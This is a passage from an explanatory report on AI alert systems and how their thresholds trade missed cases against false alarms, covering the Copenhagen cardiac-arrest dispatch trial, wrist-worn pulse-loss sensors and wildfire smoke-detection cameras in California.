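| Setting A | Divides the odds by 8 | 5.9% | 3.5% | Acts | Not act |
| Setting B | Divides the odds by 20 | 2.5% | 6.6% | Doesn't act | Act |

The responder's attitude does not change, but they follow a system prone to false alarms too readily and a more precise one not readily enough. The same could happen within one system if its alerts are more reliable for some kinds of cases than for others. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that differences in temperament or training alone explain why the emergency dispatchers passed over correct alerts and the police officers acted on false ones.

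Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, similarly question whether over-reliance explains every case in which people do worse with a computer's help. The term suggests complacency, but the responder in the table is already weighing the evidence carefully, so telling them to be more careful would not help. It would help them to know how often alerts of this kind turn out to be real, which the operator can measure and pass on.

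## Cardiac arrest alerts to emergency dispatchers

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to work out what is wrong from what the caller says. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) before the ambulance arrives. According to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, the chance of survival drops by about 10% for every minute without CPR.

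*Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of cardiac arrests, with figures ranging from 46% to 98%. The most commonly reported obstacle to recognition is agonal breathing, a gasping or snoring that occurs in 30 to 60% of patients after the heart stops. Callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing.

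Copenhagen's emergency medical service tried to reduce these misses with software that analyses calls as they happen, and tested it in a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found no other randomised trial of AI alerts for cardiac arrest calls.

### How the Copenhagen system works

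The Danish company Corti built the software. One model converts the audio of the call to text, and a second model, the classifier, uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. Corti trained the system on recordings of past emergency calls, each labeled by whether it involved a cardiac arrest.

The first step, speech recognition, itself introduces errors. Lee and colleagues describe a test on simulated French emergency calls in which a general-purpose speech recogniser had a word error rate of 35.8%. A recogniser the researchers had adapted to emergency calls still had a rate of 16.1%.

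During a live call, the Copenhagen system recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything the caller and the dispatcher have said so far. If the probability exceeds a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert reads "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the trial's registration as reproduced in MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*. The system gives no reasons for its prediction, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes.

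Because the probability changes during the call, the threshold affects when alerts occur as well as how many there are. The probability reaches a lower threshold no later than a higher one, so lowering the threshold can also make true alerts arrive earlier.

The trial report describes the threshold as prespecified but doesn't give its value or explain the choice. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, written jointly by Corti and the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), states that a pilot in the Italian region of Lombardy aimed for the highest sensitivity possible at an acceptable false alarm rate. This resembles a cap on workload, except that it limits the false alarm rate rather than the number of alerts.

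A false alarm rate that is acceptable on test calls can still mean a low PPV in live use. In the Italian pilot, the software's false alarm rate was 3.49%, compared with 0.53% for the call-takers, and its sensitivity was 3.9 percentage points higher. The reported accuracy of about 86.6% implies a sensitivity of roughly 73%. Because 42% of the test calls were arrests, about 94% of the software's alerts on those calls would have been true. In Copenhagen, where fewer than 1% of calls are arrests, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would mean that only about one alert in eight was true.

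### The test on recorded calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues ran the software on recordings of 108,607 Copenhagen emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 were for cardiac arrests (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, 2019). The software's sensitivity was 84.1%, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls, but its positive predictive value was lower, at 20.9% compared with 33.0%. It also recognised arrests sooner, after a median of 44 seconds compared with 54.

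The software missed only 10 of the 665 arrests that dispatchers had recognised, and it recognised 117 of the 253 that they had missed. Neither the software nor the dispatchers recognised the remaining 136, so about 15% of arrests would have gone unrecognised even if dispatchers had seen the alerts and acted on every one.

In the recordings, dispatchers had asked about or discussed the patient's consciousness in 96% of the arrests they recognised, but in only 87% of those that the software alone recognised. Blomberg and colleagues proposed using the alert as a "flag" to prompt the dispatcher to check consciousness and breathing again. They did not think the software should send ambulances by itself.

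### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested the alerts on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. All of the service's dispatchers took part. About 70% were nurses and the rest paramedics, with six weeks of training in handling emergency calls. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board immediately.

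The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049 of them because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged a possible arrest in 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 2,581 of these to a group in which the system showed dispatchers the alert. In the other 2,661, the system recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it, so both groups consisted of calls that had crossed the threshold.

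Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 of the randomised calls under rules they had set in advance. Most were false alerts, meaning the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no matching arrest. They also excluded repeat calls about the same incident, calls from the police, arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew, and cases where someone had started CPR before calling. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

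| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the system suppressed it.

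The software itself worked about as well as it had on the recordings. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Its specificity was 97.4%, compared with 99.6% for dispatchers, and its PPV was 17.8%, compared with 55.8%. The software was therefore close to setting A of the invented system, and the dispatchers were somewhere near setting B.

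### How much the trial could have detected

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and say that, in hindsight, they should have trained the dispatchers more. Some further calculations, which are not theirs but use their published counts, make the result look less conclusive.

Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests even when they saw no alert, so acting on every alert could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. But the researchers had chosen the trial's size to detect a difference of 10 points. They took that figure from the 2019 study, where it was the gap between software and dispatchers across all arrests. The trial included only arrests that the software had recognised, and dispatchers tend to recognise those too. In the 2014 recordings, they recognised 85% of them.

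If dispatchers had missed arrests in the alert group at the same rate as in the other group, they would have missed about 30 of the 318. They missed 22, so the alerts may have prevented about 8 misses, or roughly a quarter of those expected. This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates runs from −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points, which corresponds to anything from 5 more misses to 22 fewer.

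The researchers would have needed about 1,740 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as small as the one observed. Reaching that number would have taken about seven years at the trial's pace. The trial therefore doesn't rule out an effect on recognition, but any effect was probably well short of what full compliance would have achieved.

The evidence on speed is stronger because every recognised arrest contributes to the average. Given the reported averages and their spread, the alerts are unlikely to have saved more than about 15 seconds, whereas Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on each alert immediately would have saved 20 seconds.

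Dispatchers recognised 93% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, but they would have recognised most of those anyway. An alert could make the difference between recognising an arrest and missing it in only about 30 cases, and dispatchers still missed the arrest in 22 of them, or roughly three in four. An overall compliance figure would have hidden how often they failed to act on the alerts that mattered most. The experiments on unreliable alarms suggest several possible reasons for this, but the trial cannot show which of them applied.

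The study's design may also have hidden part of the alerts' benefit. The same dispatchers took calls in both groups, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that experience with the alerts could have improved the dispatchers' performance on calls without one. For example, a dispatcher who had received an alert after a caller mentioned snoring might ask about breathing sooner on later calls, even without an alert.

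The trial excluded false alerts after randomisation, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Dispatchers saw 2,122 of these alerts, or about four a day across the centre. The published comparison doesn't show whether they led dispatchers to treat more patients as cardiac arrests, took up time on other calls, or made dispatchers less willing to believe the next alert. The system suppressed another 2,161 false alerts, so the researchers could have compared how dispatchers handled the two sets of calls. The trial also didn't randomise calls without an alert, so it can't show whether dispatchers became less watchful on those calls. Lee and colleagues rated the trial as raising "some concerns" about bias.

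### The price of acting on every alert

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had treated every alert in the trial as a cardiac arrest, including the suppressed ones. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in one group and 32 in the other. But 1,519 of the 4,283 false alerts concerned patients who had received less than the full cardiac arrest response. Upgrading those 1,519 responses would have increased ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

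This comes to about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised. Under the cost rule, full compliance would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending a full response to someone who doesn't need it.

Many people would probably accept that exchange if recognising an arrest always saved the patient, but most patients die even when the dispatcher recognises it. Dispatchers in the trial also started CPR instructions in only 69% of the arrests they recognised. The table extends the calculation to CPR instructions and survival. Its last row assumes, for illustration, that one in ten of the additional patients whose callers received instructions would survive because of them.

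| Benefit | Additional cases under full compliance | Extra full responses for each |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest recognised | 54 | 28 |
| CPR instructions started | 37 | 41 |
| Life saved (if 1 in 10 survive because of the instructions) | 3.7 | About 410 |

The table omits the benefit of recognising the other arrests 20 seconds sooner. It also omits part of the burden of false alarms, because the 2.7% increase counts only ambulances. The protocol required a doctor's vehicle as well, and a city has far fewer of those. A doctor sent to a false alarm may be unable to reach a patient who needs one.

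False alerts are this burdensome partly because the protocol gave dispatchers only two options, ignoring the alert or sending a full response. Asking the caller to watch the patient's chest and describe the breathing takes a few seconds, so with 18% of alerts true, it would be worth doing after nearly every alert, even if sending a full response immediately would not be. This question corresponds to the further test that Pauker and Kassirer recommend for patients whose risk lies between their two thresholds. Blomberg and colleagues proposed something similar in 2019.

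### Other thresholds and newer models

In a Swedish study, Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues varied the threshold of a call-analysis model to test it at several false alarm rates, using recordings that included 851 arrests (M3 India, *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, 2021). The model recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024) reports that by the end of the call, the model had recognised 86% and dispatchers 84%.

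In a service like this one, where dispatchers eventually recognise nearly as many arrests as the software does, the main benefit of an alert is the time it saves. Lee and colleagues report median recognition times of 72 seconds for the model and 94 seconds for dispatchers. An operator choosing a threshold there should therefore weigh false alarms against earlier CPR as well as against missed arrests. The simple cost rule leaves out the time saved, because it treats an alert after 20 seconds and an alert after two minutes as equally good.

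Some arrests are hard to detect at any reasonable threshold. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) examined the Copenhagen model's errors in calls from the trial period. According to Lee and colleagues, the arrests the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that dispatchers struggle with the same calls. When a caller wrongly says that the patient is breathing normally, the software and the dispatcher work from the same wrong information, so the software adds little.

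Newer language models may extract more information from the same words. *Deep language model-based early recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* describes DyLM-OHCA, a South Korean system that uses GPT-2, an early language model, to update its estimate as the conversation proceeds. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, the developers used transcripts of 158,973 emergency calls and obtained an AUROC of 0.937. The median time to recognition was 19.7 seconds, compared with 44 to 85 seconds for conventional models.

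The summary also gives a false alarm rate of 7.6%, about three times that of the Copenhagen model. At Copenhagen's base rate, no more than 8% of such a system's alerts could be true, even if it caught every arrest. An operator could raise the threshold, but would then lose some of the speed. The system could also show an alert only after the estimated risk had stayed above the threshold for, say, ten seconds. This might remove many false alarms, because in more than half of the false positives the risk fell early in the call as the dispatcher gathered more information, while in true cases it stayed high. However, it would delay every true alert by ten seconds.

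No newer model has gone through a trial like Copenhagen's. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies of AI in cardiac arrest and found only three on recognising arrests or activating the emergency response. Two of these were Blomberg's 2019 study and the Copenhagen trial. Lee and colleagues examined 11 studies that developed models for emergency dispatch more generally. None had tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its probabilities were calibrated, so a service adopting one would have little basis for setting a threshold.

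The only other randomised trial that Lee and colleagues found, by Spangler and colleagues, tested software that helped staff decide which waiting patient should get an ambulance first when there were too few. Staff ranked patients correctly in 68.3% of cases with the software's risk assessments and 62.5% without them. Lee and colleagues judged this trial to have a high risk of bias. Its task avoids one difficulty of cardiac arrest alerts, because staff have to choose between the patients anyway and the software cannot raise a false alarm.

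### The planned Canadian study

A team led by the emergency physician Christian Vaillancourt has received $1.6 million to test AI support in several Canadian emergency call centres. The Ottawa Hospital says staff will work with the AI during some periods and without it during others. The system looks for phrases callers use in cardiac arrests, such as "not breathing right" or "making strange sounds". Unlike the Copenhagen alert, its display will show how likely an arrest is and the reasons for that estimate.

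The researchers will measure how often and how quickly staff recognise arrests, how soon they begin CPR instructions, how many patients receive bystander CPR, and how many survive. They also plan to examine whether staff trust and use the system. Because they will compare whole periods, they could include calls with false alerts and calls with no alert, both of which the Copenhagen comparison left out.

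Vaillancourt says early testing suggests that this approach could improve survival by about 5%, and that using it across Canada could save 2,000 lives a year. This looks optimistic given the Danish results. The hospital's figure of one cardiac arrest every 12 minutes amounts to about 44,000 a year, so to save 2,000 lives, the AI would have to save nearly 5 in every 100 of all cardiac arrest patients.

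In the Copenhagen recordings from 2014, the share of arrests recognised would have risen from 72% to 85% if dispatchers had acted on every alert. If the potential gain in Canada is similar, more than a third of the additional patients recognised would have to survive because of the alert. By comparison, according to Byrsell, 12% of all Swedish patients with a cardiac arrest outside hospital survived in 2022. Earlier CPR for patients whom staff already recognise would add to the benefit. Canadian centres may also have more room for improvement, since bystanders there start CPR in only half of cases.

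### Wrist sensors that call for help

Software that analyses emergency calls can help only if someone calls. Roughly half of cardiac arrests outside hospital have no witness, and fewer than 5% of those patients survive, according to *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026). Survival can reach 30 to 50% when someone sees the arrest and starts CPR promptly. A wristband that detected the loss of a pulse and called for help could alert dispatchers to patients they would not otherwise hear about in time.

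Edgar and colleagues' wristband shines light into the skin and measures the change in blood volume with each heartbeat. The software raises an alert if the strength of this signal falls 67% below the wearer's average over the previous two hours and the signal no longer looks like a pulse for at least 10 seconds. It cancels the alert if it detects four more pulse beats. Each of these numbers is part of the alert threshold. Waiting longer than 10 seconds, for instance, would filter out more brief losses of signal but delay every true alert.

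The researchers tested the wristband on intensive care patients as doctors withdrew life support. They adjusted the software on two groups of patients, then tested the final version on 23 others. It detected all 23 arrests and raised one false alert. The researchers counted an alert as correct if it came between 15 minutes before the pulse disappeared and 2 minutes after, because blood pressure falls gradually in these patients. Arrests at home are often more sudden, and people at home move around, which can disturb the sensor.

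The low base rate is a much greater problem for wristbands than for emergency calls. The test group had one false alert in about 172 hours of recordings, or roughly one a week for each wearer, though a single event is too few for a reliable estimate. Edgar and colleagues put the incidence of cardiac arrest outside hospital at 50 to 100 per 100,000 people a year. For even half of the alerts to be real in general use, an average wearer could have only one false alert every 1,000 to 2,000 years, which is at least 50,000 times lower than the rate in the test group. Giving the wristbands only to people at high risk would relax this requirement, because arrests would be more common among them.

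Edgar and colleagues envisage letting wearers cancel an alert before the device notifies anyone, which could also reduce the number of false alerts that reach emergency services. This suits cardiac arrest unusually well, because a person in cardiac arrest cannot cancel a real alert. It would work less well for false alerts when the wearer is asleep or has left a loose wristband running. The countdown also delays help for real arrests. If the chance of survival falls by 10% per minute, waiting 30 seconds for a response would reduce it by about 5%.

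Google's Pixel Watch 3 was the first commercial smartwatch to detect loss of pulse automatically, according to *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* (2026). Edgar and colleagues report that it had a sensitivity of only 53 to 72% in tests that simulated a loss of pulse in healthy volunteers and stunt performers. For a product that healthy people wear all day, a low sensitivity may be acceptable if it keeps false calls rare. Wearers would otherwise have no detector, so each arrest the watch catches is a gain, provided that nobody leaves a high-risk relative alone because of it.

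*First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (2026) describes how researchers identified an intensive care patient's cardiac arrest from smartwatch data, again after doctors had withdrawn life support. Edgar and colleagues are now studying home use. Until results from such studies are available, the European Resuscitation Council's 2025 guidelines recommend using wearable cardiac arrest detection only within formal research programmes.

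## Smoke alerts from wildfire cameras

In California, the fire service usually learns of a wildfire when someone calls 911. A fire that starts at night in a remote area can burn for hours before anyone calls. Cameras on mountaintops and towers can show the smoke earlier, but there are too many images for staff to watch, so software searches them for smoke and sends an alert.

ALERTCalifornia, a programme at the University of California San Diego, has about 1,240 such cameras, according to *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026). The company DigitalPath supplies its software, and its alerts go to the 21 command centres of Cal Fire, the state fire agency. Pano AI, a private company, sells a similar service to utilities, forestry companies and government agencies in 17 US states, Canada and Australia. In both systems a person checks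 each detection before fire crews set out. Cal Fire staff do this for ALERTCalifornia, and Pano AI uses its own analysts.

### From camera to fire engine

Each ALERTCalifornia camera turns full circle every two minutes and takes 12 photos per turn, according to GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*. The software draws a red box around anything that resembles smoke. Kauffman's *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection* reports that the software also uses other cameras to pinpoint the location and displays a percentage confidence that the fire is real.

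Staff at a command centre or a regional intelligence centre then decide whether they are looking at a fire. They consult other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and people on the ground, according to KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*. In *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025), Phillip SeLegue of Cal Fire says that trained personnel review every alert.

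In July 2025, one alert came at 2:33 a.m. for a fire near Auburn that nobody had reported. The Grass Valley command centre verified it and sent engines, and crews put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 by 30 feet (about 9 by 9 metres).

During the 2023 pilot, DigitalPath's engineers also vetted each detection by hand first, according to TNN Support's *California deploys AI-powered wildfire detection systems*, which summarises a New York Times report. Just before 3 a.m. one night that summer, a text message woke Scott Slumpff, a Cal Fire battalion chief. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?*, the message said that an anomaly "has been confirmed in your area of interest". The engineers' check may explain that wording. CBS News reports that Slumpff then confirmed the fire himself before he sent crews.

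Analysts at Pano AI review detections before the company alerts customers. In March 2026, its software flagged what looked like smoke in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then alerted the state's forest service and the state's largest electric utility. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres (2.8 hectares).

False alarms take up the time of whoever screens the alerts. Pano AI's customers pay about $50,000 a year for each camera, which includes screening by analysts at a round-the-clock centre. If Pano AI lowered its threshold, its analysts would have more images to check, but customers would not necessarily receive more false alarms. In California, a lower threshold would take up more of the time of command centre staff, who also have other emergencies to handle. The Grass Valley centre alone processes more than 85,000 emergency calls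 a year.

Some hospitals screen alerts about patients in a similar way, and in both settings the screening allows a lower alert threshold. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) describes another camera system whose designers made this choice. They favoured high sensitivity and accepted some false alarms because staff on duty would verify alerts, but they warn that more false alarms add significantly to the staff's workload.

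A false alarm wastes far more effort if it gets past the screener. The Express Tribune describes the response to a 2023 alert, when a fire captain called in about 60 firefighters, with seven engines, two bulldozers and two water tankers. Unlike Copenhagen's dispatchers, a command centre doesn't have to choose between a full response and none. Patrick Roberts of the RAND research institute told Pineda and Peterson that people still have to decide whether to send help right away or monitor the fire.

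Screeners can also reject real fires. In *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*, Dewangan, Pande and others (2022) showed three colleagues with experience of classifying smoke images one randomly chosen image from each of 62 fire sequences, together with the image before it. On average, they recognised the smoke in only 74% of the images that contained it. Many of these images came from the first minutes of a fire, when the smoke was faint, so screeners should do better on images that have already triggered an alert. The result still suggests that screeners need more than one or two still images. Experienced fire lookouts told the developers of an early Californian system the same thing, and the developers then added a sequence of recent images to each notification.

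### Why the number of images governs the threshold

ALERTCalifornia's system processes more than 7 million images a day, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), an article published by its partner Microsoft. At that volume, a false alarm rate that looks excellent in a laboratory test would overwhelm the command centres.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two detectors small enough to run on a camera. When set to miss about 5% of images with fire or smoke, they raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the other images. At these rates, 7 million images a day would produce 84,000 to 210,000 false alarms. Even the lower figure means 4,000 a day for each command centre, or nearly three a minute. The system flagged about ten fires a day in 2025, so the lower rate would produce some 8,500 false alarms for every fire flagged.

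This conversion is only an illustration. Many of the fire-free images in Sandireddy's test set show scenes that people could mistake for fire, so the false alarm rate on ordinary hillsides is probably lower. One bank of fog would also trigger alarms in many consecutive images, which staff could dismiss together. Even so, the rate would have to fall a long way, to about 1 in 70,000 images, for the system to send no more than 100 false alarms a day.

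DigitalPath reports reaching roughly that level. Caulfield writes in *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California* that the company's system reduced about 8 million images a day to about 100 alerts in 2023, but also that it detected 50 to 300 events a day. In NVIDIA's *From Embers to Algorithms*, DigitalPath describes the problem as detecting fires in pictures while also keeping the amount of data manageable for people, which in practice is a cap on workload.

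An ordinary test set is too small to show whether a system meets such a target. Sandireddy's test set contained about 2,000 fire-free images. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 70,000 would most likely raise no false alarms on them, and the same is true of a detector with ten times that rate. The operator therefore has to measure the rate on live cameras.

### A threshold that limits missed fires

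Sandireddy mainly studies how to choose a threshold that keeps misses below a set limit. His detectors draw boxes around possible fire or smoke and give each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simplest rule uses the highest box score as the score for the whole image, and the system raises an alarm if that score reaches the threshold.

Developers often set the threshold at a round number such as 0.25 or 0.5. At 0.5, one detector (YOLOv8n) missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other (YOLOv5s) missed 8.4%. But both were trained on the same image collection, and their AUROCs were almost identical (0.993 and 0.995). Their scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so 0.5 means something different for each detector.

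Sandireddy's alternative needs a set of *n* images that are known to contain fire or smoke, and a target miss rate α. The operator runs the detector on these images, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, with 1,150 images and a 5% target, α(*n* + 1) is 57.55, so *k* is 57. The system then raises an alarm for any image that scores at least as high as the 57th lowest.

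The rule works because a new fire image, if it resembles the others, is equally likely to take any of the 1,151 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the 57th score is therefore at most 57 in 1,151, or just under 5%. Statisticians call this method split conformal prediction. It doesn't require calibrated scores, and it needs only 19 fire images for a 5% target or 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, *k* is zero and every image triggers an alarm.

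Sandireddy split his test images in half at random 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. He tested two detectors, three rules for turning box scores into an image score, and three target miss rates. In all 18 combinations, the average miss rate was at or just below the target. For the 5% target with the simplest scoring rule, the typical threshold was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other.

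| Target miss rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day at 7 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 35,000 to 105,000 |
| 5% | 1.2% to 3.0% | 84,000 to 210,000 |
| 1% | 6.7% to 21.9% | 469,000 to 1.5 million |

False alarms rise steeply at the 1% target because the detectors drew no box on some fire images. Those images score zero, which is below any useful threshold. The highest false alarm rates came from a scoring rule that ignored boxes covering less than 0.1% of the image. Some of those boxes contained the only sign of a small, distant fire, so ignoring them meant lowering the threshold almost to zero.

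Like any ceiling on misses, the method does not limit false alarms. It also guarantees only the average miss rate across all kinds of fire image. At the 5% target, both detectors found more than 99% of the images that showed flames and smoke together, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those that showed smoke alone, short of the intended 95%. Smoke is often the first sign of a wildfire that a distant camera can see, so a camera network using this threshold might miss more than 8% of the images that matter most to its operator. The operator could instead set the threshold using smoke-only images, but that threshold would be lower and cause more false alarms.

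*Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) reports that when its system missed smoke in one image, it usually detected the smoke in a later image, once the plume had grown. Raising the threshold therefore mostly delays alerts, although a system can still miss some fires entirely. In the test by Dewangan and colleagues, the software never detected one fire because its smoke rose directly behind a transmission tower.

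The harm from a delayed alert depends on who else might report the fire. Where many people live nearby, someone usually calls within 15 minutes, so an alert after 20 minutes adds little. In a remote forest at night, an alert after 20 minutes could still come hours before the first call. Because a missed fire would do more harm there, the operator should use a lower alert threshold for remote cameras at night than for cameras overlooking a town by day.

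### How early systems filtered out false alarms

Before the current generation of AI, Cal Fire and other Californian agencies deployed an automatic smoke detection product called ForestWatch but abandoned it because of its many false detections, according to *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning* (Govil, Welch and colleagues, 2020). The paper also cites a trial in Alberta, Canada, where ForestWatch initially raised more than 300 false alarms a day. Adjusting the camera settings reduced this to between 10 and 30.

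Govil and colleagues' system monitored 65 cameras in Southern California. It divided each image into overlapping squares and scored each square for smoke. They published what remained after each stage of filtering, using data from nine days in October 2019.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Images scanned | 184,160 |
| Squares scored | 13,568,602 |
| Squares scoring above 0.5 | 5,273 |
| Images with a square above its adjusted threshold | 1,873 |
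| Notifications after removing repeats | 494 |
| Notifications that showed smoke from a real fire | 103 |

The adjusted threshold dealt with glare, fog and haze that return at the same time each day. For each square, the software found the highest score from the previous three days within a two-hour window around the current time. It then set the threshold halfway between that score and 1. For example, a square that had reached 0.4 at this time of day would need 0.7 to trigger an alert. This cut false alarms by 30%, but smoke that appears where the sun usually glares needs a higher score to trigger an alert than smoke elsewhere.

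After sending a notification from a camera, the system sent no more from that camera until an hour had passed without detectable smoke. This spared staff dozens of alerts about the same fire, but if a second fire started in view of the camera while the first was still smoking, the system would not send a new notification.

After this filtering, 21% of notifications showed real fires. About 43 notifications a day were false, or 0.66 per camera. Dewangan and colleagues point out that the field test didn't report how many fires the system missed, so its false alarms can't be weighed against its missed fires.

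*Lessons learned from operating a public wildfire detection system* (Govil, 2021) reports that by April 2021 the system covered 100 cameras and raised 20 false alarms a day, or one per camera every five days. The developers had added a filter that discarded the sky well above the horizon, which removed many clouds. Another filter scored four more squares of the image, each shifted diagonally from the suspicious one, and dropped the alert if none of them scored above 0.5.

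Govil says the developers added filters because "users are less tolerant of false positives than they claim to be". He suspects that investigating several false notifications makes the next one seem less urgent. This is an operator's impression and not a measurement, but it fits the experiments on alert fatigue. If users do overstate their tolerance, a workload cap based on how many false alarms staff say they would accept could be too high.

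If today's 1,240 cameras each raised one false alarm every five days, Cal Fire would get about 250 a day, or 12 for each command centre. At the 2020 rate, it would get about 820 a day, or 39 per centre. Staff could plausibly check 12 a day alongside their other work.

### Confirmation over time, from other angles and by a second model

Newer systems use more evidence before they send an alert, for example by checking whether the smoke persists. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tested this check on 49 video clips. It cut false alarms from 52% of the harmless clips to 4%, and the system still detected 23 of the 24 fires. The 4% is a single false alarm in 25 clips, so the true rate could be several times higher.

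In the same study, filtering detections from single still images by colour, size and confidence cut the false alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but sensitivity fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. The filters made the detector stricter without giving it new evidence. Extra images add evidence of movement, which helps because smoke rises and spreads differently from a passing cloud.

If a second camera shows smoke in the same place, the detection is more likely to be real, and staff can locate the smoke where the two lines of sight cross. DigitalPath also combines views of the same fire into one notification, which reduces the number of alerts even when all of them are true. A second camera provides weaker confirmation when the same fog bank misleads both, and requiring two cameras to agree would miss fires that only one can see.

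The third approach is to have a second, stricter model confirm what a sensitive first model finds. *Scalable Automated Video Labeling for Early Wildfire Smoke Detection*, by Nagaraja, Zhao and Bartos, proposes such a pair and tests each model separately on 144 fires from 2023 to 2025, using images from the 40 minutes before ignition and the 40 minutes after.

| | Sensitive first model | Stricter second model |
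|---|---|---|
| Sequences with smoke correctly detected | 111 | 110 |
| Sequences with a false alarm | 10 | 4 |
| Sequences with no detection | 23 | 30 |
| Average time to detection | 7.0 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

The abstract reports no false positives across these sequences, but the results table lists four for the stricter model. The 144 sequences add up to only eight days of footage from one camera. At that rate, 1,240 cameras would raise about 620 false alarms a day.

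Nagaraja and colleagues didn't report how the two models perform when used one after the other. If the second model had to confirm every alert, the pair could detect no more than the 110 fires that the second model found on its own, and many alerts would come several minutes later. An operator could avoid that delay by showing screeners the first model's detections immediately and using the second model to decide which to check first.

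General-purpose AI models can't yet easily replace these specialised detectors. *AI4Fire* (2026) gave six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, images from 17 fires that burned in 2026. The models recognised smoke in 51% to 64% of the smoke images, all of which were taken at least five minutes after the plume became visible. When they also received a reference image for comparison, they recognised smoke in 55% to 74%, but four of the six raised more false alarms. The other two raised none in either test. With only 84 clear images in that comparison, even a model that raises false alarms on 1% of clear images would have had about a 43% chance of raising none.

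### When there is no alert

Before the AI was introduced, command centre staff turned the cameras and watched the screens for smoke themselves. Some centres had more than 20 cameras, far more than one operator could follow. SeLegue told the Los Angeles Times that staff now need to look up only when the AI detects something. This is reliance in Meyer's sense, and the agency intends it. A former captain at Grass Valley told Kauffman that the system frees up staff hours at the centre.

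The loss is probably small in most places, because tired operators with too many screens missed a lot, and the public still calls 911. But remote areas at night have the fewest people to report a fire, and some detectors also do worst at night. Nagaraja and colleagues' stricter model missed 30 fires, 14 of them at night. In 2023 a Cal Fire deputy chief said the agency's system needed help at night and with clouds.

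Lookout towers provide little backup. According to GovTech, California once had more than 600 and now has 217. Only about 50 of those have regular staff, mostly volunteers. The decline began long before AI, as mobile phones and aircraft made the towers less useful.

Staff could also treat the absence of an alert as evidence against a caller's report. In Santa Barbara County, someone reported what looked like a boat on fire. The AI had flagged nothing, and firefighters who checked the cameras saw only thick sea fog. They were right to check, because the AI might also have missed a real fire.

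### Fires detected before anyone called

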